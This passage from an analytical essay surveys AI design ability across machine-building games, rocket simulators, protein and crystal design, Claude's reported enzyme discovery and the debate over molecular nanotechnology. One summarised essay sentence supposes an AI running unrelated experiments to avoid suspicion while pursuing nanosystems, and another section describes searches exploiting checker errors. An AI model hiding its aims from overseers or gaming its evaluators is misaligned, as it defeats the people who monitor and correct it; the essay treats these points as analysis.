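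The content of those reports also affected the results. Gemini averaged 15.7 when it could read about broken parts and the boulder's path, and ask for further details, but 9.7 when it saw only the score. Claude's average fell from 9.1 to 5.8. A designer can't tell from a score of 5 whether the arm was too short or the tower fell over. But o3 did slightly better with the score alone.

Skilled people are still far ahead of these models in the harder tasks. In the flying task, an experienced Besiege player's machines reached an average height of 256, compared with about 31 for the best model. In the delivery task, where the machine carries a large stone across rough ground, the player averaged 89 and Gemini 33. The two were nearly equal in lifting, where the player succeeded in all ten trials and Gemini in 9.8 on average.

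The researchers also recruited 57 non-experts. Each watched a ten-minute video, practised for 20 minutes and then had up to 90 minutes to build a machine for throwing or delivery. Half worked from a plan by Gemini. People outperformed the models at throwing and did about as well on average at delivery. People often abandoned a mechanism and started on a different one, while the models usually kept adjusting their first one.

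People also seemed to predict their machines' behaviour better than the models did, but the two rates are hard to compare. The researchers judged people's predictions from questionnaires and recordings, and the models' predictions by searching their texts for words such as "stable" and "failed".

### One catapult, from plan to revision

Zhang and colleagues publish the full record of a catapult that Gemini 2.5 Pro designed. The plan called for a wide base, a tower with a motor on top, and a long arm ending in a container for the boulder. Gemini turned this plan into a list of 14 blocks, in which the tower was a single column of wooden blocks.

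Before any simulation, another copy of Gemini inspected the design. It found that the column had no bracing and predicted that the column would collapse under the weight above it or shatter when the motor started. The simulated version also had a counterweight and two elastic bands, but its tower was still a single column.

The top block of the tower broke within half a second. Gemini then requested the positions of the tower, the motor and the arm during the first moments of the throw, along with the lengths of the bands. It concluded that the motor and counterweight together put too much force on the tower, and that the bands twisted it by pulling unevenly. It removed the counterweight and both bands, and predicted that the tower would hold and the boulder would fly in a clear arc, though not as far as it might have.

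This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but the positions recorded in the same report show the boulder flying more than eight metres backwards, away from the target, while the motor moved forwards. The motor was quite possibly turning the arm the wrong way, and removing the other parts would not correct that. The revision also left the tower without bracing, although this was the main fault found in the inspection. The paper doesn't give the revised machine's score.

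The example fits the researchers' finding that most failures come from the wrong orientation, a missing support or a part attached in the wrong place, and far fewer from formatting mistakes. Gemini could describe what a catapult needs. When the researchers gave its plans to other models, those models built machines that looked more like catapults and often scored higher, but the plans didn't close the gap. A model can describe a mechanism correctly and still get the construction wrong.

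### What practice on the task added

Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family as the one that learned to design rockets. They first trained it to imitate nearly 10,000 valid machines designed by Gemini, along with Gemini's reasoning. They then trained it on scores from the game and compared 50 machines from each stage. When they skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning still raised the best scores, but only to 5.9 for throwing and 24.1 for movement.

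| | Throwing, valid | Throwing, average | Throwing, best | Movement, valid | Movement, average | Movement, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11 of 50 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 46 of 50 | 4.97 | 19.1 |
| After imitating Gemini's machines | 9 of 50 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 40 of 50 | 4.67 | 20.2 |
| After imitation and practice | 11 of 50 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 42 of 50 | 5.05 | 45.7 |

The best machines got much better, but the averages hardly moved, and most of the throwing machines were still invalid. In the rocket-landing task, by contrast, practice raised the average design from 2 points to 94. This is probably because a slightly longer fin usually changes a rocket's flight only slightly, so the scores show which changes help. A catapult with one part facing the wrong way may not throw at all, and a score of zero doesn't show how to improve it.

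Practice mostly refined the kinds of machine the model already built. The researchers counted how many blocks must be added, removed or replaced to turn one of its catapults into another. In a run that started from the original model, this number fell from 10.9 early in training to 2.4 at the end. For catapults built by human players, it was 15.7. This resembles the finding that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The loss of variety may not matter to a laboratory that needs only one good design, unless all the model's designs share a flaw.

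One comparison tests whether practice at one kind of design helps with another. The model trained to design throwing machines was also asked to design vehicles, and its best scored 43.7, more than twice the original model's best. But only 28 of its 50 vehicles were valid, compared with 46 for the original, and its average score was slightly lower. One good vehicle out of 50 is weak evidence that the skill transfers, and both tasks use the same blocks in the same game.

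The models seem to have learned from general training roughly what size of rocket to build and that a catapult needs an arm and a pivot. They seem to have learned the exact values from practice with a simulator, which worked very well in the rocket tasks but only occasionally in Besiege. Robots similarly learned what objects are for from the web and how to handle them from recordings.

Nothing in these tests suggests that a designer must be trained on images. DeepSeek-V3 was close behind the best models at designing rockets, and Qwen2.5-7B beat the human expert without processing any pictures. In a simpler version of the throwing task, where one copy of the model designed the whole machine at the start, the text-only model Kimi K2 averaged 11.3 after feedback and Gemini averaged 11.1, though these averages are from only two and three machines respectively. Seeing pictures of the machine while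 working helped Codex 5.5, whose final average for throwing was 5.9 with pictures and 1.4 without, but its best machines scored about the same either way.

None of these studies compared models that differed only in their earlier training, and none tested an agent trained only in games, so the results don't show whether practice in StarCraft or with a robot's body would have helped. All the models tested now have successors, and language models improved so quickly at unfamiliar games during 2026 that scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what the best ones can design now.

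### Factories and buildings

Other groups have found similar weaknesses in larger projects. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests models in Factorio, a game in which players mine raw materials and build automated factories. A model can attempt 24 set tasks with fixed resources, or build the largest factory it can on a new map.

The models Hopkins and colleagues tested did well at short tasks and discovered some useful improvements, such as switching to electric drills. But they failed to set up more complex production, such as a line that makes electronic circuits. The researchers attribute these failures to weak spatial reasoning and difficulty working out what had gone wrong.

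The same two problems appear in Besiege, although structures in Factorio don't collapse. A Factorio factory fails because a machine is in the wrong place or never receives its materials. A fault early in the line may show up only at the end, so the designer has to trace it back through many steps. Designing a factory is closer to designing a complete nanosystem, in which parts have to supply one another, than to designing a single bearing.

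*BuildArena* (2025) tests how well language models can build structures that must support, transport or lift something in a physics simulator. The models give their building instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of engineering design ability.

### Why the checker matters

In all these tests, a program written by someone else determines which designs are good. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, relies on such a program even more heavily. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the results.

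AlphaEvolve returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It also keeps programs that differ from one another, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. This guards against the narrowing that occurred when Qwen practised building catapults.

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists hardware circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. The new version passed the company's correctness tests, and engineers included it in the design of an upcoming AI chip. This was a small change to a circuit that people had designed. Engineers can check digital circuits more reliably than designs in most other areas of engineering, because they can define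 exactly what a circuit should output for every input, and software can often prove that two versions always agree.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 2% of a model's proposals would work. A single try succeeds 2% of the time, but the chance that 100 independent tries include at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Real tries are often not independent. If a model misunderstands how a pivot works, it may make the same mistake a hundred times. Even when one of the hundred designs is good, somebody has to find it.

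Suppose a simulator accepts every good design but also wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. If 20 of 1,000 proposals work, the simulator accepts those 20 and 49 of the 980 that don't, so only 20 of the 69 accepted designs, or 29%, work. Someone who builds four accepted designs chosen at random has about a 75% chance of getting at least one that works. That may be good enough for a model rocket, but not for a machine that takes years to build.

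The result is much worse when good designs are rarer. If only one proposal in a million works, the same simulator accepts about 50,000 bad designs for every good one. A second simulator with the same error rate helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. With 20 good designs in 1,000, about 89% of the designs that pass both would then work. The second simulator doesn't help if both leave out the same force, because they will then accept the same bad designs.

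A search for high scores also tends to find the checker's mistakes, because it keeps any machine that scores well, including one that exploits an error in the simulator. In the throwing task, for instance, a machine could have carried the boulder forward or let it roll. Zhang and colleagues put a wall around the building area to prevent this, and in the reinforcement learning they gave no points unless the boulder rose above three metres.

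Writing a good checker can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of scientists who use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They recognized much of what they needed only after seeing early results. Part of the engineering knowledge in a successful design therefore comes from the people who wrote the checker. A model that designs nanosystems this way would need people, or another system, to know in advance what a good nanosystem does and how to measure it.

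### From simulated designs to real ones

The rockets and the Besiege machines were tested only in simulation. In several documented flights, the RocketPy simulator predicted the peak altitude to within 2%. An error of 2% would lower a rocket's score in the altitude task by about one point, so the trained model's 3.4-point lead over the human expert might hold if the rockets were built and flown.

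The simulated rocket landed 12 metres from the target, an error of about 0.2% over 5.65 kilometres. That is much smaller than RocketPy's known error for height. If the wind is one metre per second stronger than expected, a rocket that hangs under its parachute for 100 seconds lands roughly 100 metres off. The 12-metre result shows how closely the design fits the simulator, but is little guide to where a real rocket would land.

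Besiege is further from real engineering. Zhang and colleagues note that its physics is simplified and its parts standardised, and that their tests leave out material properties, manufacturing, tolerances, safety margins and cost. The simulator also builds every machine exactly as the model describes it, so if a catapult fails, the fault must be in the design. None of these tests therefore requires a model to distinguish a bad design from a cracked beam or a faulty measurement.

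In 2025 Ava Pun and colleagues trained a language model to design toy-brick structures, with a check that removed bricks that would make the structure fall. People and robot arms then built some of the designs. The bricks are made in a factory to very close tolerances and click together in known ways, and the finished structures only had to stand still. Anyone who tries to build a diamond-like bearing will have no such ready-made parts.

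## Nanoscale design so far, and what it was built on

Molecular designers have one kind of ready-made part, the amino acid, which comes in 20 standard types. Living cells make proteins by joining amino acids into a chain that folds into a shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and laboratories can get cells to produce many chains that never existed in nature. A protein designer therefore only has to choose the order, not invent a way to build the result. This is a large part of why most of the working molecules that AI systems have designed so far are proteins.

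### Networks trained on molecular data

The most successful protein-design systems are specialist networks trained on molecular data, not text-only language models or embodied agents. David Baker's group at the University of Washington built one of them, RFdiffusion. It uses *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators, in which a network learns to remove random noise.

Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, describe how they trained it. They took structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists have measured, and recorded a position and an orientation for each amino acid. Then they scrambled each structure in up to 200 steps. In the standard form of the method, the position after step t is

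xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original position, ε is a random displacement, and aₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The network receives the scrambled structure and predicts the original. Its error is the average squared difference between the two.

To design a new protein, the network starts with amino acids in random places and predicts what structure they might have come from. The first prediction hardly looks like a protein. A program moves the amino acids slightly towards the predicted positions, adds some noise and runs the network again, typically about 200 times. Each random start leads to a different protein. A user can also fix part of the structure, such as a target for the new protein to attach to, and the network designs the rest around it.

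RFdiffusion produces only the shape of the chain. For each shape, a second network, ProteinMPNN, usually generates eight amino acid sequences that should fold into it. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the structure of each sequence, and Watson and colleagues kept the sequences whose predicted structure was high-confidence and close to the shape they wanted.

The researchers tested 11 designs for a common barrel-shaped protein in the laboratory. At least eight dissolved, withstood heat and absorbed light as the design implied. Light absorption shows the rough proportions of coils and sheets in a protein, but can't locate individual atoms. Electron microscopy gave much more exact evidence for a protein designed to attach to a molecule on the influenza virus, showing a structure nearly identical to the design.

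Watson and colleagues took RoseTTAFold, a network that had learned to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and fine-tuned it to remove noise. A network that started untrained did far worse after the same amount of noise training. Learning to predict the structures of natural proteins evidently helped RoseTTAFold to design new ones. None of the game experiments tested this kind of transfer to design.

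ESM3, which Thomas Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to a language model. It learned from a huge number of protein sequences, written with one letter per amino acid, and from structures and descriptions of function that its developers had converted into tokens. The developers hid some of the tokens, and the network learned to fill them in. To generate a protein, it starts with most of the tokens missing and fills them in.

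The developers used ESM3 to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. About 17 of the first 88 designs glowed measurably, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*, a study by another group. The design they developed further was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. A second round produced a much brighter protein. It shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review.

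Both networks learned from records, as a text-only language model does, and neither was trained by taking actions. But their records are unusually good, because evolution had already tested natural proteins in living things, and by 2023 the Protein Data Bank held more than 200,000 measured structures. Nobody has an archive of stiff molecular machines, working or broken, for training a similar network.

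### Language models that run the specialist tools

General language models have also helped design proteins, mostly by deciding which specialist programs to run and what to do with the results. Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco described such a system, the Virtual Lab, in Nature in 2025. It uses several copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound. One copy leads the project, others act as specialists in fields such as immunology, and another looks for mistakes. The copies held written meetings, in which human researchers contributed about 1% of the words, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

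Swanson and colleagues used the system to design nanobodies (small proteins that work like antibodies) that would attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The language model made the main decisions. It chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones, picked three specialist programs, wrote code to use them, and devised a formula to combine their results into a single score.

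*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), explains how the three programs did the molecular calculations. ESM, an earlier relative of ESM3, estimated whether each change to a nanobody was plausible given the proteins found in nature. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the nanobody and the virus protein would fit together, and Rosetta estimated how strongly they would bind.

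The system proposed 92 nanobodies, and Swanson's colleagues made and tested them. One gained the ability to bind to two recent variants, and another to one. More than 90% dissolved properly when bacteria produced them, which mainly shows that the changes hadn't ruined the original nanobodies. IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery* gives 90% as the share that bound to the original virus, but Kim and colleagues connect the figure with solubility. Binding is only a first step towards a treatment, because a protein can attach to a virus without stopping it.

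The share of words is a poor measure of how much people did. Outside reviewers of the preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, point out that a person had to correct errors, including basic ones in reading and writing files, and prompt the system between the three programs. The reviewers also wanted a comparison with simpler methods, such as asking ChatGPT alone. Without one, we can't tell whether the meetings helped, or how many of the 92 designs would have worked if a biologist had spent an afternoon using the same programs.

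A newer system needs less help. *Latent-Y* (2026), a report by Latent Labs on its own product, describes a language-model agent that starts from a written request, reads the scientific literature, chooses where on the target a nanobody should attach, and runs the company's specialist network, Latent-X2, to generate designs. One request was for nanobodies that block IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation.

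The agent's first database search for a structure of IL-6 returned a different protein. It noticed this from the description and found a suitable structure. It then generated 500 designs for each combination of five places on IL-6 and four nanobody frameworks, 10,000 in all. Only one region of the protein gave designs that passed the computer checks, and most of those designs used the same framework. The agent dropped the combinations that had failed, varied the successful ones, and after about 18,500 designs had 118 distinct candidates. It selected 88 for laboratory testing.

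Biochemists measure binding strength by a concentration, K. If C is the concentration of the nanobody, the fraction of target molecules with a nanobody attached is C/(C + K), so a smaller K means stronger binding. The best IL-6 design had a K of 12.5 nanomolar, which is strong enough binding to interest drug developers. Latent-Y produced at least one working nanobody for six of nine targets. For each of those six, between 1% and 28% of the tested designs bound.

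This is a fairly good example of using test results to search for a better design, the third of the four engineering skills. However, the test results came from Latent-X2 and other programs, and the agent did not revise its designs after the laboratory tests. The company's claim that the agent makes experts 56 times faster is weaker, because it is based on comparing five runs with ten experts' estimates of how long the work would have taken them.

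In both projects, the language models supplied general knowledge and a plan, and specialist networks supplied the details about molecules. GPT-4 had much the same role in Minecraft, where somebody else's program handled the movements. An agent trained only on StarCraft could not have read the request or the papers. Game practice might still make an agent better at deciding when to abandon a failing approach, but neither project tested this.

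### Crystals written as text

A language model can also write down the position of every atom itself. Nate Gruver and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning LLaMA-2, a text-only model, on crystals written as text. A crystal consists of one small cell that repeats in all directions, so the text needs only the cell's side lengths and angles, and the element and position of each atom inside it. Caesium chloride, for example, has a cubic cell with sides of about 4.1 ångströms (0.41 nanometres). It has a caesium atom at (0, 0, 0) and a chlorine atom at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with positions given as fractions of the side lengths.

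To judge a new crystal, the researchers calculated

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best alternative),

where E is the energy per atom, and the best alternative is the lowest-energy combination of known materials with the same overall composition. If ΔE is large, the crystal tends to turn into something else. If it is small, the crystal may survive, as diamond does although graphite has slightly less energy. The largest version of LLaMA-2 produced crystals with a small ΔE about twice as often as a specialist diffusion network.

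This is some of the best evidence that training on text prepares a model for molecular design, although the model also needed thousands of example crystals. Larger models respected crystal symmetry better, so something in ordinary pretraining seems to have helped. But the crystals were tested only by calculation. Nobody made them, and some compounds with low calculated energies are very hard to make.

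Later work combined the two kinds of network. In FlowLLM, which Anuroop Sriram and colleagues introduced in 2024, a fine-tuned language model writes a draft of the crystal and a second network moves the atoms into better positions. FlowLLM produced stable crystals more often than earlier methods. A similar gap between rough form and exact placement appeared in machine design, where language models got the overall shape of a catapult roughly right but put the parts in the wrong places.

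A crystal is also much easier to design than a machine. Its unit cell usually has no more than a few dozen atoms, none of them has to move, and an error of a few hundredths of an ångström in their positions hardly matters because the atoms settle into place.

### The enzyme that Anthropic announced

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that its models had made the discovery with only high-level direction from people. The system is natural, so Claude did not design it, but the claim is relevant because it concerns what a general model can find in existing records.

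According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They looked at more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote reports on them. One copy noticed an enzyme's gene, found in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The copy counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

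Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that the whole arrangement, which it named ART, was new. ART also includes a second protein of unknown function. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work, that nobody yet knows what ART does, and that other scientists had not reviewed the preprint. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

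Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of New York Times reporting, says that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and that he worries Anthropic used them for training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

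If Anthropic is right, Claude found the pattern independently, though after Mestre's group did. If his drafts were in the training data, Claude might have been repeating what it had read, and the result would be much weaker evidence of its ability. People outside the company can't inspect the training data to find out.

Even by Anthropic's account, the discovery required noticing an unusual pattern in an enormous archive, much as Don Swanson noticed the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. That ability is valuable when such an archive exists, but it would help less with designing a diamond-like bearing, because no database contains an overlooked one.

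### From proteins to stiff machines

Some designed proteins already have moving parts. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues reported proteins shaped like rings and axles, which they had designed with Rosetta. These assembled themselves, and electron microscopy showed the rings in several positions around the axles. The result is recognisably a bearing, but it has no motor, so only heat moves the ring, in no particular direction. Watson and colleagues used RFdiffusion to design proteins that join into symmetrical rings and larger structures. Proteins can therefore assemble themselves, which Drexler's stiff parts would not do.

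Stiffness matters because heat constantly shakes molecular parts. If something holds a part in place with stiffness s, the typical distance that heat moves it is

√(kT/s),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre limits this distance to about 0.02 nanometres. With a stiffness of 0.1, it is 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. A machine that holds its tool so loosely could easily put an atom in the wrong place. Enzymes get around this by enclosing the molecules they work on, but each kind of enzyme can do this only for certain molecules. Drexler wanted stiff machines that could place many kinds of molecular fragment at any chosen position.

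The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that this could not work. To control a reaction, he said, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and there is no room for so many manipulators. Atoms would also stick to the manipulators. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley said that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would press reactive molecules together mechanically instead of using enzymes.

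Drexler was right that Smalley had partly attacked a different proposal, but this did not show that Drexler's own would work. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed would achieve. It recommended research aimed at experimental demonstrations.

Freitas and Merkle had already begun planning one. Their group simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the pair, press it onto the surface, and then let go. In the simulation, the pair bonded to the surface readily, but tearing it off took less energy than leaving it behind. With germanium atoms at the tip of the tool, the placement failed in four runs out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation of the same kind of tool, it succeeded every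 time. Without an experiment, it is hard to know which simulation to trust.

Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham tried to do the experiments. After ten months of work on diamond, the group had only a few poor images of the surface and could not have seen whether a placement had succeeded. The calculations about the best tool for diamond were of no use until someone could get clear images. The group switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and used a microscope's tip to flip atoms on the surface between two positions by mechanical force.

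Work on silicon has continued. In 2025 researchers introduced inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscopy, in which specially made molecules on a silicon surface react with the microscope's probe. They repeatedly removed single hydrogen atoms from the probe and hope to extend the method to other elements. In the same year the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported that it had made an 11-qubit quantum processor by placing phosphorus atoms very precisely in silicon. The processor works, but it has no moving parts and its phosphorus atoms lie in a flat layer.

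As of 2026, nobody seems to have published an example of even a simple three-dimensional machine built by placing atoms mechanically. Drexler's minimal assembler would have about 20 million atoms. A microscope that placed one atom every second, without failing or pausing, would need about 230 days to build it, and current experiments are far slower and far less reliable than that.

Agents that learn by acting have made a small contribution here. In 2020 Philipp Leinen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to pull single molecules off a metal surface with a microscope's tip. In 2022 I-Ju Chen and colleagues trained another to move single silver atoms to chosen places. These agents sensed and acted on the molecular world directly, so they count as embodied agents, though with an unusual body. They learned a skill that people find hard to describe in words, but somebody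 else had decided what to move and where. Both agents learned from the microscope, without practice in games or with ordinary robots.

### Whether experiments or ideas are missing

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an online essay, argues against some people's view that an AI could make up for all the missing experiments by thinking better. The essay accepts that a very intelligent system could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some.

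The essay considers the objection that engineers often design complicated things that work the first time. An experienced engineer can do this with a circuit board because other people have tested every chip on it and published how each one behaves. Nobody has done this for the parts of a non-biological nanosystem. An AI that wanted to avoid suspicion could run unrelated experiments, but these would teach it little about nanosystems. The author thinks building a nanosystem will take major laboratories and repeated failures, and that people could probably delay it by years if they wanted to. But the author expects this argument to weaken over the coming decades if factories and laboratories become more automated.

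Errors also accumulate in a design that has to work the first time. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, about as many as Drexler's minimal assembler has moving parts, and each has a 95% chance of working as predicted. If the chances are independent, all 100 work with a probability of

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If a design has 100 parts and each independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 37%. But if engineers can test each part and replace the bad ones, even a 50% chance per part would be good enough.

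One reply to the essay is that a good designer would expect some predictions to be wrong. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by making them stronger than necessary. If each of the 100 parts had a backup that worked on a different principle, also with a 95% chance of success, the chance of both versions failing would be 0.25%, and the whole machine would have about a 78% chance of working. But a backup helps only if somebody can build it and, as with a second simulator, if it doesn't share the first version's mistake.

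The laws that govern atoms at this scale are known, but simulating them exactly is impossible for all but very small systems. Chemists therefore use approximations such as density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. The standard form of this method takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. If 200 atoms take a minute, 20 million would take 10¹⁵ minutes, or almost two billion years.

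Commenters on the essay argue that a designer would never need to do that calculation. Transistor designers simulate the flow of charge in detail, but circuit designers use a few simple rules for each transistor. A nanosystem designer could likewise simulate a bearing carefully once, then treat it as a simple part. Larger simulations also take much less computing with networks trained on the forces in small clusters of atoms. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, for training such networks.

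I find no example of stiff molecular machinery among the main groups in that collection, which are biomolecules, metal complexes and electrolytes.

A network trained on it might therefore be unreliable for the strained bonds of a diamond-like bearing. Someone could run the missing calculations without a laboratory, but calculations can give conflicting results for the step that matters, as the two simulations of the carbon-placing tool did. Simulation also can't show that a surface is too hard to photograph.

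Some also reply that people have extracted only a small part of the information in existing data. One commenter points out that the internet already contains many measurements against which an AI could check its simulations, such as how water heats up, which depends on how a vast number of molecules interact. Another argues that people need constant experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes, and that a system that made fewer could combine many weak pieces of evidence into a firm conclusion. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit shows that this sometimes works. But data can help to choose between theories only if they predict different data, and water may heat up the same way whichever simulation of the carbon-placing tool is right.

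Both sides can use the history of protein folding. A commenter recalls people saying in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, yet AlphaFold 2 later largely did so with far less intelligence. That is a reason for some suspicion of confident claims about what computation can't do. Another commenter answers that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, especially in long loops. More importantly, DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so computation could replace new experiments on proteins only after people had done a great many.

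If the essay's argument is right, the decisive facts are missing from a text-only model's training data because nobody has discovered them. More text of the same kind would not supply them, although a text-trained model could plan the experiments and interpret the results, as Latent-Y's agent did with its computer checks. If the replies about existing data are right, a text-only model is in a much better position, because its training data includes more of the relevant evidence than any person has read. It would then need the ability to draw the right conclusions from that evidence, including the new concepts on Yudkowsky's list.

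A game-playing agent gains little under either view. It has no chemical data to draw conclusions from, and its games contain none of the missing facts. The best argument for it is that laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, so a system that learned by acting might choose them better. That is plausible, but Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to choose experiments by reading records of them. Accurate simulation would help agents that learn by acting far more, because they could practise on molecules millions of times, as the small Qwen model practised on rockets. Their skill would then come from the molecular simulator, and they would not need to train on games such as StarCraft.
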